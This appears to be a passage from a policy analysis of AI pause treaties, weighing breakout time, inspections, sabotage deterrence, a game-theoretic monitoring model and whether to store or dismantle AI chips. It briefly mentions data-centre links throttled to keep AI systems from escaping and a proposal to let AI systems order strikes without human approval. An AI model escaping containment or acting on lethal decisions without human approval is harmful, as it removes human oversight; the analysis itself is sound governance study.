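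Better instruments can shorten only the first steps. Inspectors would save about nine days by opening a hundred records a day instead of ten. Seals that reported a break by radio would save up to a month at a warehouse. Most of the remaining delay is political, and the parties could reduce it by agreeing beforehand that certain findings, such as a refusal to produce a sealed record within two days, automatically count as a breach.

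Agreeing on such a rule would be easier than applying it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A wrongly assumes that China's political system is open to independent auditors and that the American government can direct companies quickly. He adds that outside experts can supply technical knowledge but not legal authority or procedures for settling disputes. If he is right, the slower figures in the table are the ones to plan with.

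## Judge whether the warning is long enough

A warning is long enough if other governments can stop the training run before it ends, or at least keep the breakaway state from benefiting from it. They could demand an explanation, impose sanctions, resume their own training, sabotage the run or attack the site. The fast responses need either the breakaway state's cooperation or preparations that began long before the breakout.

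### What other governments could do

Under the MIRI draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues started from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too many for AI. If the answer doesn't resolve the complaint, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the state must open the suspected site within 24 hours. During that time, foreign officials may search vehicles leaving the site. These searches would catch chips, but a model's weights can be sent out over a network. The procedure is quick, but it works only if the state still wants to be in the agreement.

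Sanctions are slow and cannot remove chips the state already holds. The UN Security Council imposed them on Iran several times before Tehran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They would matter most while the state was still converting its chips to training. If its data centre lacked the switches for training, suppliers could delay it by three months or more by refusing to deliver them. An intact training site needs only spare parts from abroad.

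A rival could also resume its own training. This would end the pause but may deny the breakaway state a lead. The rival's chips would probably be under the same restrictions, so it would have to go through the same stages. With the central values of the worked estimate, a state with 100,000 H100s at an intact site needs 23 days to prepare and 145 to train. If a rival took eight weeks to conclude that a breakout was under way, it would have 89 days left to train after its own preparation, and would need about 160,000 chips to finish on the same day. If its chips could only run finished models, it would also need three months to refit them.

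Scher and colleagues cite several examples of sabotage and force: Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iraq ended its cooperation with UN inspectors on 31 October 1998, and American and British forces attacked 46 days later, on 16 December. In 1990–91, the American-led coalition began its air strikes 168 days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iran had openly exceeded the limits of its nuclear deal for six years before the 2025 strikes. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the two states with most of the world's AI chips do, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

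Article XII of the draft would authorise such attacks as a last resort. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would publish the targets and the conditions for stopping, and the other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. But a state that had just broken the agreement might well treat the attack as aggression anyway.

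| Response | Time needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal inquiry | 5 days, plus any inspection | The state wants to stay in the agreement |
| Sanctions | Months to years | The state still needs foreign equipment or gives way to economic pressure |
| Resuming one's own training | 3 to 15 weeks before the run (worked estimate) | The rival has enough chips and accepts a race |
| Cyber sabotage | Days to months (assumed) | Agents already have access and can strike repeatedly |
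| Air strikes | 46 days in 1998, 168 in 1990–91 | Forces are within range and leaders accept the risk of war |

### Deterring a breakout by threatening sabotage

If the threat of attack keeps every state in the pause, nobody has to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect such threats to arise even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and use bombs and missiles only as a last resort. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the world may drift into this situation by default, and it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the other was doing.

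Many critics doubt that these conditions hold. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has unclear red lines and limited visibility, and that victims of sabotage would struggle to identify the attacker. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is hard to follow from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence, including a red line that others can monitor, a credible ability to act and a threat that outweighs what the state would gain. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at AI systems that do AI research on their own. MIRI replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack.

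A consolidated stock would remove some of these difficulties. Expelling inspectors is a much clearer red line than a gradual rise in research automation, and governments would know where the chips were. MIRI itself recommends moving the red line back to chip production and the concentration of chips in data centres. An agreement would also avoid a circularity in MAIM. MAIM's proponents expect the threat of attack to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government without inspections doesn't know when to carry out the threat.

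Consolidation would not make sabotage more decisive, however. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11 per cent of 100,000 chips on the first day of training, the 145-day run would take 163 days. Corrupting the model might delay the state even less, because engineers can restore a saved copy. In war games that one MIRI writer has seen, the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed but neither stopped. A few games are weak evidence, but no precedent contradicts them.

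If sabotage can only delay a run, deterrence has to rest on the threat of something worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which would leave only the threat of ballistic attack and make the situation dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by stressing stabilising measures. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so the threats will exist whether or not anyone designs them well. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would be fast enough.

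Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would build the threat of retaliation into the agreement. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other side to keep running. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* accepts the logic but doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side dares to strike first, whereas this agreement needs the victim of a breach to strike first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. To keep the other side from rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy by the 2030s in the scenario.

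Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb data centres without human approval. This looks reckless, since inspectors at a single site could expect several false alarms a year. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the people behind Plan A, rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. A critic of the AI Futures Project says the plan describes the stalemate in detail but has almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions.

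### Li Gan's model of monitoring

Deterrence does not require certain detection. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University calculates how likely detection must be for deterrence to work. He considers a leading country and a follower that both stop improving their AI models, though either could secretly start again.

The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed while the leader stayed frozen. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from what spreads to it from the leader, and less remains to learn as the gap closes. The leader must detect the breach and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan's "response window" is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. That corresponds to breakout time minus response time,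 so the margin is positive whenever the detection delay is shorter than the window.

Each country compares four outcomes. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out successfully. Continuing to develop AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
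|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.6 |

Honest compliance is worth 2.5. This is calculated from a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half the control, or 0.9 × (1 + 2), minus 0.2 for the loss from pausing. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't discover it in time, but if the rival does, the result is a race worth only 1.0. Cheating and complying are therefore equally attractive when the chance of timely discovery is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

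Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a country was cheating:

chance of discovery within the window = 1 − e^(−m × window)

The chance reaches 32 per cent when m × window is 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. A low rate of findings is therefore enough for deterrence at the start of the pause.

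Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring, which lowers each one's payoff by 27 × m in the same units as the values above. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

The window shrinks the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months even though nobody uses it to improve models, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use.

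| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Minimum m | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would still accept the pause at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9.

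A country that ignored the deterrent would probably succeed. At the minimum m, a secret advance escapes timely discovery 68 per cent of the time. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would accept, it would escape 51 per cent of the time at the start of the pause. Bringing that down to 10 per cent would require an m of 0.19, more than three times the most they would accept. Gan's condition protects an agreement only against a government that weighs costs and benefits as he assumes. It does not protect against one that values dominance more highly or overestimates its ability to hide.

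Inspectors at a declared site could make far more than 0.032 findings a month. In the earlier sampling example, checking ten records a day would produce nearly three. Gan's units do not give the cost of this in dollars, but others have estimated small costs for inspecting data centres. His slow rates fit hidden sites better, since years could pass before a tip arrives.

The date when the pause stops being acceptable depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would be acceptable until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to one. If the leader needed one month to restart, the pause would stop being acceptable at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needed two months, at month 10.9. A three-month restart, the central estimate for refitting a site that can only run models, would reduce this to about seven months. If negotiators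 weakened the links between chips to slow a breakout, they would also slow the leader's response.

Two countries with equal computing power have less time. A follower six months behind would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and at Gan's baseline cost the two would never agree to one. Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors could verify it, the pause would remain acceptable until month 25.5.

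Gan acknowledges the limits of these figures. He has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he takes his lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He assumes findings are always true, so the model leaves out false alarms. He also assumes that being overtaken is itself a disaster. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, so the breakout gains the follower nothing if all that matters is finishing first.

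The threat to restart may not be believable either. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the table with those of the scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a completed pause carries a 2.3 per cent chance. A leader facing those odds would rather let the follower advance than join a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4. This deterrent is thus least useful to the people most afraid of AI, who would have to stop the run by other means.

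### If the stock of chips stops growing

The assumption that computing power doubles every six months may suit a pause in which factories keep supplying new chips, but not one in which governments freeze the stock. With growth set to zero in Gan's equations, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up whether it starts on the first day of the pause or later, because neither the gap nor the computing power changes. The window never falls to 6.89 months, and nothing in the model makes the pause unacceptable as time passes.

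Freezing the stock would help equally matched rivals less. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in about five months instead of 4.4, which is still too short to sustain a pause at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. Halving that cost would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months. The rivals could then keep the pause going as long as the stock stayed frozen, but if their stocks were growing, they would have to give it up after about five months.

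To hold the stock constant, governments would have to control chip factories as well as data centres. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production to prevent a stockpile that would shorten a later breakout, though it would allow modest growth on top of replacements. Plan A would instead allow rapid growth. Forethought calculates that computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If one would have taken a year without the agreement, it would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033. After a collapse in 2040 it would take less than a day, so detection within days would be too slow.

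Forethought tentatively prefers to freeze hardware first and let software improve slowly, mainly because governments could add chips later if this turned out badly but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. It admits that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and that progress through more computing is probably safer. Software progress also shortens breakout time. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a 145-day run shrinks to 48 days after one year with the same chips, so freezing hardware keeps Gan's window open only if governments also restrict research.

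### How long a breakout should take

Negotiators could also choose the breakout time first and set the other limits to achieve it, as the Iran deal did with its one-year target. The September 2026 LessWrong post that argues for a target of two to three years applies this method to AI. Breakout time would be how long it takes to get from the models that the pause permits to an AI that can either improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks.

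The author's main reason is that AI progress speeds itself up. A strong model helps its developers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the rest. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model should therefore take less time than the fifth before it, and a limit just below the danger level would leave hardly any warning. This acceleration also makes estimates unreliable, so the target is well above the one year the author considers necessary. That year is meant to give slow institutions enough time to respond, since many of them hold top-level meetings only once a year.

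Under this approach, limits on models and limits on chips could substitute for each other. Allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model with twice as many. The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and lower the limit to the model before it.

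The author believes that AI is one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, which is less than the target. Governments would therefore have to roll back AI capabilities, and the author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. By the author's own figures, this would gain little time, because a state could start from the best open models, which are six to eight months behind. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives 18 to 32 months, and the low end misses the target.

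A state could also train the destroyed model again. If it controlled a million H100s at an intact site, a run of Grok 4's size would take about five weeks, including preparation. Destroying weights would delay a breakout by years only if governments also controlled the chips and no one had hidden a copy. The moving limit also creates a bad incentive, because a company or government without a top model could leak an efficient method and force its rivals to destroy theirs.

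The hardest objection is that nobody knows how many FLOP lead to an AI that improves itself, so two honest analysts could estimate that the same stock is one year or five years away from producing one. In Iran, inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and the remaining dispute was about how fast engineers could connect machines. The author would accept the uncertainty about the FLOP threshold and compensate by setting a longer target breakout time. But a government asked to destroy a model worth billions of dollars would probably cite that uncertainty as a reason to refuse.

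Governments can at least calculate how many chips a warning target allows if they measure the warning to the end of a frontier run. The Grok 4 run needs about 14.5 million H100-days at 40 per cent of peak. For the run alone to last one year, governments would have to keep each state from using more than about 40,000 H100s. The limit would be about 20,000 for two years and 13,000 for three. The United States has about 15 million H100-equivalents and China at least one million, so neither country could keep its stock ready for training if the target were years. The limit would also fall to a third of its previous level every year if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate.

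### Applying the margin test

The test needs a breakout time, a detection delay and a response time. For an open breakout, the Iraq precedents combine detection and response into one total, measured from the breach to the first attack. The next table subtracts three such totals from the fastest breakout times in the worked estimate. The first is an assumed 21 days, with one week to agree that a breakout is under way and two weeks for an attack or shutdown that governments have prepared in advance.

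| Starting condition | Fastest breakout | Margin if prepared (21 days) | Margin at the 1998 pace (46 days) | Margin at the 1990–91 pace (168 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact site, further training of an existing model | 6 days | −15 | −40 | −162 |
| Intact site with 1 million chips, new model | 19 days | −2 | −27 | −149 |
| Intact site, new model | 110 days | 89 | 64 | −58 |
| Site that only runs models | 125 days | 104 | 79 | −43 |
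| Chips in storage, no site | 230 days | 209 | 184 | 62 |

All rows except the second assume 100,000 chips. Only the stored chips pass at every pace. The two middle rows pass if governments act as quickly as in 1998 and fail if they take as long as in 1990–91. With central breakout times instead of the fastest, the intact site takes 168 days, which leaves no margin at the 1990–91 pace. The site that only runs models takes about 200 days if chips start training as technicians connect them, or about 255 if none start until the refit is finished, which leaves a margin of about one to three months. That margin is still thin, because the estimate is uncertain by months.

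Further training of an existing model is the worst case. It takes 26 days under the central assumptions, so prepared governments would have five days to spare, but those acting at the 1998 pace would be 20 days late. Only a response within hours or days could stop it reliably, and no diplomatic procedure is that fast. A large intact site would require an equally fast response, since even prepared governments would miss the fastest breakout there by two days. How much this matters depends on how much stronger a few weeks of training would make the model, which nobody can predict.

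A warning that is long enough for an unprepared state may be too short for one that prepares before the breach. A state that refits its data centre under a pretext and prepares its software in secret can break out only about 100 days after expelling the inspectors, if it works as fast as possible. Governments could still respond in time at the 1998 pace, but not if they took eight weeks to agree on what had happened and another 46 days to carry out the attack.

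A year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would cut the fastest breakout from an intact site to about 42 days. Prepared governments would still have a margin of three weeks, but governments responding at the 1998 pace would be four days late. After three years, the same site could finish in about 13 days, too soon for even prepared governments to respond in time. An agreement that provides enough warning when governments sign it can therefore stop doing so before its first review conference, which the MIRI draft schedules for the third year.

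The margins hold only if the response works. An attack that disabled a tenth of the chips would delay the run by a couple of weeks, so governments would have to repeat it or cut off the site's power. Resuming their own training would not stop the run. Sanctions could help in the cases in the last two rows, where the state may still need foreign equipment.

Hidden sites give too little warning unless intelligence agencies find them before training begins. The 300,000 H100-equivalents that governments might fail to locate could finish the Grok 4 run in 48 days, long before anyone confirmed the site, so even the fastest response would come too late.

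## Choose whether to keep, disable or dismantle the chips

Governments that have gathered the chips must then decide what to do with them. Their choice can add months to breakout time, whereas inspections cannot. They could leave the chips running under inspection, weaken the links between them, store them, place them where a rival could destroy them, or dismantle them. People would keep the AI they use today if the chips stayed running, but would lose most of it if governments dismantled them.

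### MIRI's case for keeping the chips running

Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in use. They grant that these chips could make breakout time too short, and that a country might need a decade or more to break out if governments decommissioned both the chips and the industry that makes them. Rebuilding that industry would also be conspicuous. But they do not think a longer breakout time clearly justifies shutting off every AI chip, because they believe governments can track the chips and check what they compute. They expect that governments with strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop a rogue state even if it had chips.

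Letting countries keep chips also gives them a reason to join, because the parties would deny chips to any country that stayed outside. Owners would keep their property, and those whose small clusters had to move could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A country that withdrew would lose this permission and have to hand over its clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

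Replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $600 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, although newer chips provide the same speed for less. The US government must pay compensation when it takes private property, so dismantling the chips could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, not counting the lost services.

Tracking and enforcement shorten detection delay and response time, but not breakout time. If the state trained a new model on 100,000 chips at an intact site, prepared governments would have 89 days to spare. But training an existing model further could take six days, so a prepared attack or shutdown that took two weeks would come eight days late, even if every government agreed on the first day that a breakout was under way.

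MIRI could fairly object that it measures breakout to superintelligence, which may need far more than one frontier run. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence takes a hundred times the FLOP used for Grok 4. A state would need about 40 years with 100,000 H100s and four years with a million. All 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States, working on the same run, would need about 97 days. The draft would let the Executive Council limit chip production, but a country could keep the chips it already had. MIRI's argument is therefore much more convincing for a country with one large site than for the United States.

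The withdrawal rule would also be hard to carry out there. To remove 15 million H100-equivalents within the twelve-month notice period, the United States would have to take out about 41,000 a day, nearly 40 times xAI's claimed pace for installing its second 100,000 chips. Removing chips is easier than connecting them, but a government planning a breakout would have little reason to hurry.

MIRI's preference also depends on what current AI models can do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. AI agents can now do much of the programming and troubleshooting for a training run, so chips kept running for permitted uses could help a state prepare for a breakout.

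### Slowing the chips or switching them off

Limiting the links between servers would affect users little, but it would also delay breakout only slightly. The fastest breakout rises from 110 days to 125, and the central estimate rises from about 170 days to 200 if training starts while technicians are still refitting the site. Most of the potential delay depends on where the old switches and cables go. A state can reinstall them if they are in a nearby warehouse, but having to buy new ones under sanctions might take another three months. Negotiators should therefore have the removed equipment shipped abroad or destroyed.

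Limiting the links between chips would probably do least to slow the fastest kind of breakout, which uses reinforcement learning. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which each group of chips can do alone. Each group also needs fresh copies of the weights, but sending a terabyte at 25 gigabits per second takes a little over five minutes, a small loss if the copies are replaced every few hours. The chips that calculate updates to the weights would still need good links, but they could be a small share of the total.

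The MIRI draft would also allow limits on the chips' arithmetic speed, memory speed and number formats. An arithmetic limit could slow training much more than answering users. If governments held each chip to 20 per cent of its rated speed, a training run that normally reaches 40 per cent would take 290 days instead of 145. Chips generating answers at about 8 per cent of that speed would hardly slow down, although they would take longer to read long documents. However, engineers who control the site could remove a limit that exists only in software.

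Switching off an intact site adds little breakout time for what users give up. They lose everything the site provided, yet a government that seizes it can turn the power back on. A shutdown does make unauthorized use easier to detect, because any sign of the chips drawing power would be suspicious. This makes it useful as a stopgap while inspectors install their equipment.

A remote off switch would be more useful if it worked against a state that had physical control of the chips. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could hold one, but the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block its use against itself. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut off the other country's clusters. They cite an estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop. That estimate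 is for controls against a state that tampers in secret and fears being caught. A state that has openly broken the agreement no longer fears being caught, and its engineers can open the servers.

### Storing the chips away from buildings and switches

Storage provides the longest warning of any arrangement that leaves the chips intact and under their owner's control. The fastest breakout from storage takes 230 days. The MIRI draft would make some preparations easier to see. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so any unannounced move would be a breach, and inspectors could watch the moves. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, which would stop a state from writing off chips and keeping them.

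Users lose the computing power of any chips that are stored, so governments would be tempted to store only some of them. Partial storage works only if very few chips stay in use. If the United States stored 95 per cent of its computing power, it would still have about 750,000 H100-equivalents running. Working as one cluster at an intact site, they could finish the Grok 4 run in about 19 days. Governments that stored only some chips would need to place tight limits on the rest. They would also need to limit empty data centres nearby, because those sites could cut months from the 230 days.

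### Placing chips within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported when Plan A appeared on 9 July. Its scenario therefore allows many more chips. To keep them safe, it puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, and makes their chips depend on "continue" messages from the rival country. These measures are meant to make the growth reversible. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the computing power the other has added since the deal began, partly with kill switches, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

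This could allow the fastest response of any arrangement. If each message lasted a day, China could stop a forbidden American run within a day of deciding to, without launching a missile. The location would serve as a backup, because an American government that had disabled the switches would still have to defend a site in Mongolia for as long as the run lasted. That would be very hard for the 110 days needed to train a new model, but perhaps feasible for the six days needed for further training.

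Forethought warns that a state planning to break out could disable the switches in secret and fly in troops to defend its data centres. It suggests forbidding each country from having military forces near its own sites abroad. The state could also copy its weights and new methods elsewhere before the attack, and keep a lead while both sides rebuilt.

Plan A would partly guard against the copying. According to Astral Codex Ten, its data centres would have outside connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures are meant mainly to keep AI systems from escaping. A connection that took twenty years to send one terabyte would run at about 13 kilobits per second, slower than an old dial-up modem. A research site might manage with that, but a site serving millions of customers would need far more.

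The arrangement also puts the rival's data centres within reach of the state that breaks out, so that state can prepare to destroy them as soon as the rival discovers the breach. Forethought includes this in its account of how a state would cheat. The rival then has to fear a first strike as well as a lost race, and it may attack on weak evidence.

Retaliation would also hurt China more than the United States. Chips from before the deal stay out of reach in what the plan calls cold storage, and the United States owns most of them. By Forethought's figures, the American and Chinese shares of the world's computing power in 2040 are 35 and 20 per cent, but their shares of the stored chips are 80 and 8 per cent. If both sides destroyed each other's new data centres, China would fall from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. Retaliation would therefore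 leave China relatively weaker whichever side had broken the deal. Washington would know this, so the threat deters the United States less than it deters China.

Forethought doubts that either government would retaliate, because these losses would be certain and immediate while the danger from the other side's AI would still be in dispute. If a third power such as Europe also caught up, and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither could stop a European breakout alone, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within its reach.

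Siting chips abroad would work better in a pause with a frozen chip stock than in Plan A. In a pause, a state would need months to train a new model, which gives its rival time to confirm the facts and overcome its reluctance to act. In Plan A, the number of chips grows so much that by 2040 the rival might have less than a day to respond.

### Restricting supply, or dismantling the chips

Two proposals in the debate over Plan A would leave the world with fewer chips. The first is Plan S, a shutdown of AI development. The AI Futures Project itself describes it as an alternative, and one of the project's members wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". The second, "Plan A*", came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who had spent months working on the scenario. It would keep much of Plan A but heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve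 slowly. The proposer thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A* is one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

The claim of 15 to 30 years is a guess that depends on how much a chip shortage slows research. It would slow research somewhat, because researchers need chips for experiments. One reader put the share of algorithmic progress that depends on large-scale computing at about 90 per cent, but gave no source. Even slow progress adds up over that period. If the FLOP needed for a given level of ability fell by a third each year (a 1.5-fold improvement, compared with 3-fold historically), a run that takes 145 days on 100,000 H100s today would take about eight hours after 15 years. To keep that run above three weeks for 15 years, governments would have to hold the yearly improvement below about 14 per cent. Restricting supply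 stops breakout time from shrinking as chips accumulate, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips that already exist.

The AI Futures Project objects to Plan S mainly because it thinks the agreement would probably break down eventually. Alexander cites the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If the chips survived a shutdown of several decades, the race could resume as soon as the agreement failed.

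One reader of the scenario responded that governments should dismantle the means of making chips as well. They would destroy much of the existing stock, the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines that print circuits, and the equipment for building those machines, and disperse the engineers. The strongest argument for dismantling is that after a collapse, a state without chips or factories would still be years from a frontier run. Every other arrangement depends heavily on inspectors or rivals who can still act.

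Destroying only the chips would achieve much less. If the world's computing power doubles every six months, as Li Gan assumes, factories can replace the whole stock in half a year. The factories are a manageable target because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to agree, China has a growing chip industry of its own, and the same factories make processors for phones. Another reader conceded that limits on lithography would be politically much harder than a ban on AI, because they would affect all computers. Scher and colleagues do not show how they arrived at "a decade or more". They seem to assume that a country cannot keep any working factories or rebuild quickly with the engineers it has.

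A member of the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling would make hidden chips more dangerous. Today a secret stock of 100,000 H100s would be half a per cent of the world total, and the United States alone could respond with 150 times as many. If governments destroyed the declared chips, that secret stock might be the largest in the world, and nobody could respond by restarting their own training. Governments would also have to find 99.5 per cent of the chips to leave only 100,000 hidden, and the project expects them to find 98.5 per cent.

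Ageing would shrink the hidden stock but might not make it harmless. If the chips fail at a steady rate and last five years on average, about 13,500 of the 100,000 would still work after ten years, and the Grok 4 run would take them almost three years. In its reply, the AI Futures Project imagined that a hidden team would have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient by then, which would cut the run to between 11 and 107 days. The danger would be much smaller if most of the chips wore out at about the same age, or if a small secret team could not improve its methods that fast.

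Governments could keep a small reserve of declared chips to respond to a hidden project. But unless intelligence agencies find more of the missing chips, a reserve small enough to prevent a quick breakout will be too small to match a hidden stock. For the Grok 4 training run alone to take a year, a state could have no more than about 40,000 H100s. A hidden project with 100,000 would finish the same run well before that state could.

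### The arrangements compared

The last column gives the time a state would need to get back to a working cluster, not counting any preparation or training. The times are for 100,000 H100-equivalents, except in rows that cover the whole chip industry.

| Arrangement | Stage it lengthens | New weakness | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running under monitoring | None; it shortens detection delay | Permitted AI use can help the state prepare | Days to three weeks |
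| Switched off at an intact site | Almost none; any power use becomes a warning | Users lose the service for little extra time | Days to three weeks (assumed) |
| Running with limited links | Building a working cluster | Further training of existing models may slow little | Three weeks to five months, or four to eight months if the parts must come from abroad |
| Stored without a site | Building a working cluster | An empty data centre nearby cuts the time | Four to 13 months |
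| Within a rival's reach | None; it shortens response time | Either side can strike first, and the victim of a breach may not retaliate | Days if the state defeats the switches and holds the site (assumed) |
| Restricted supply of new chips | None now; it slows later shrinkage of the main run | Better algorithms still shorten the run | No delay for existing chips |
| Dismantled, with factories intact | Getting chips, then building a cluster | Hidden chips matter more | About half a year for new chips, plus any building work |
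| Dismantled along with the chip industry | Getting chips | A hidden stock may have no rival | A decade or more, by MIRI's estimate |
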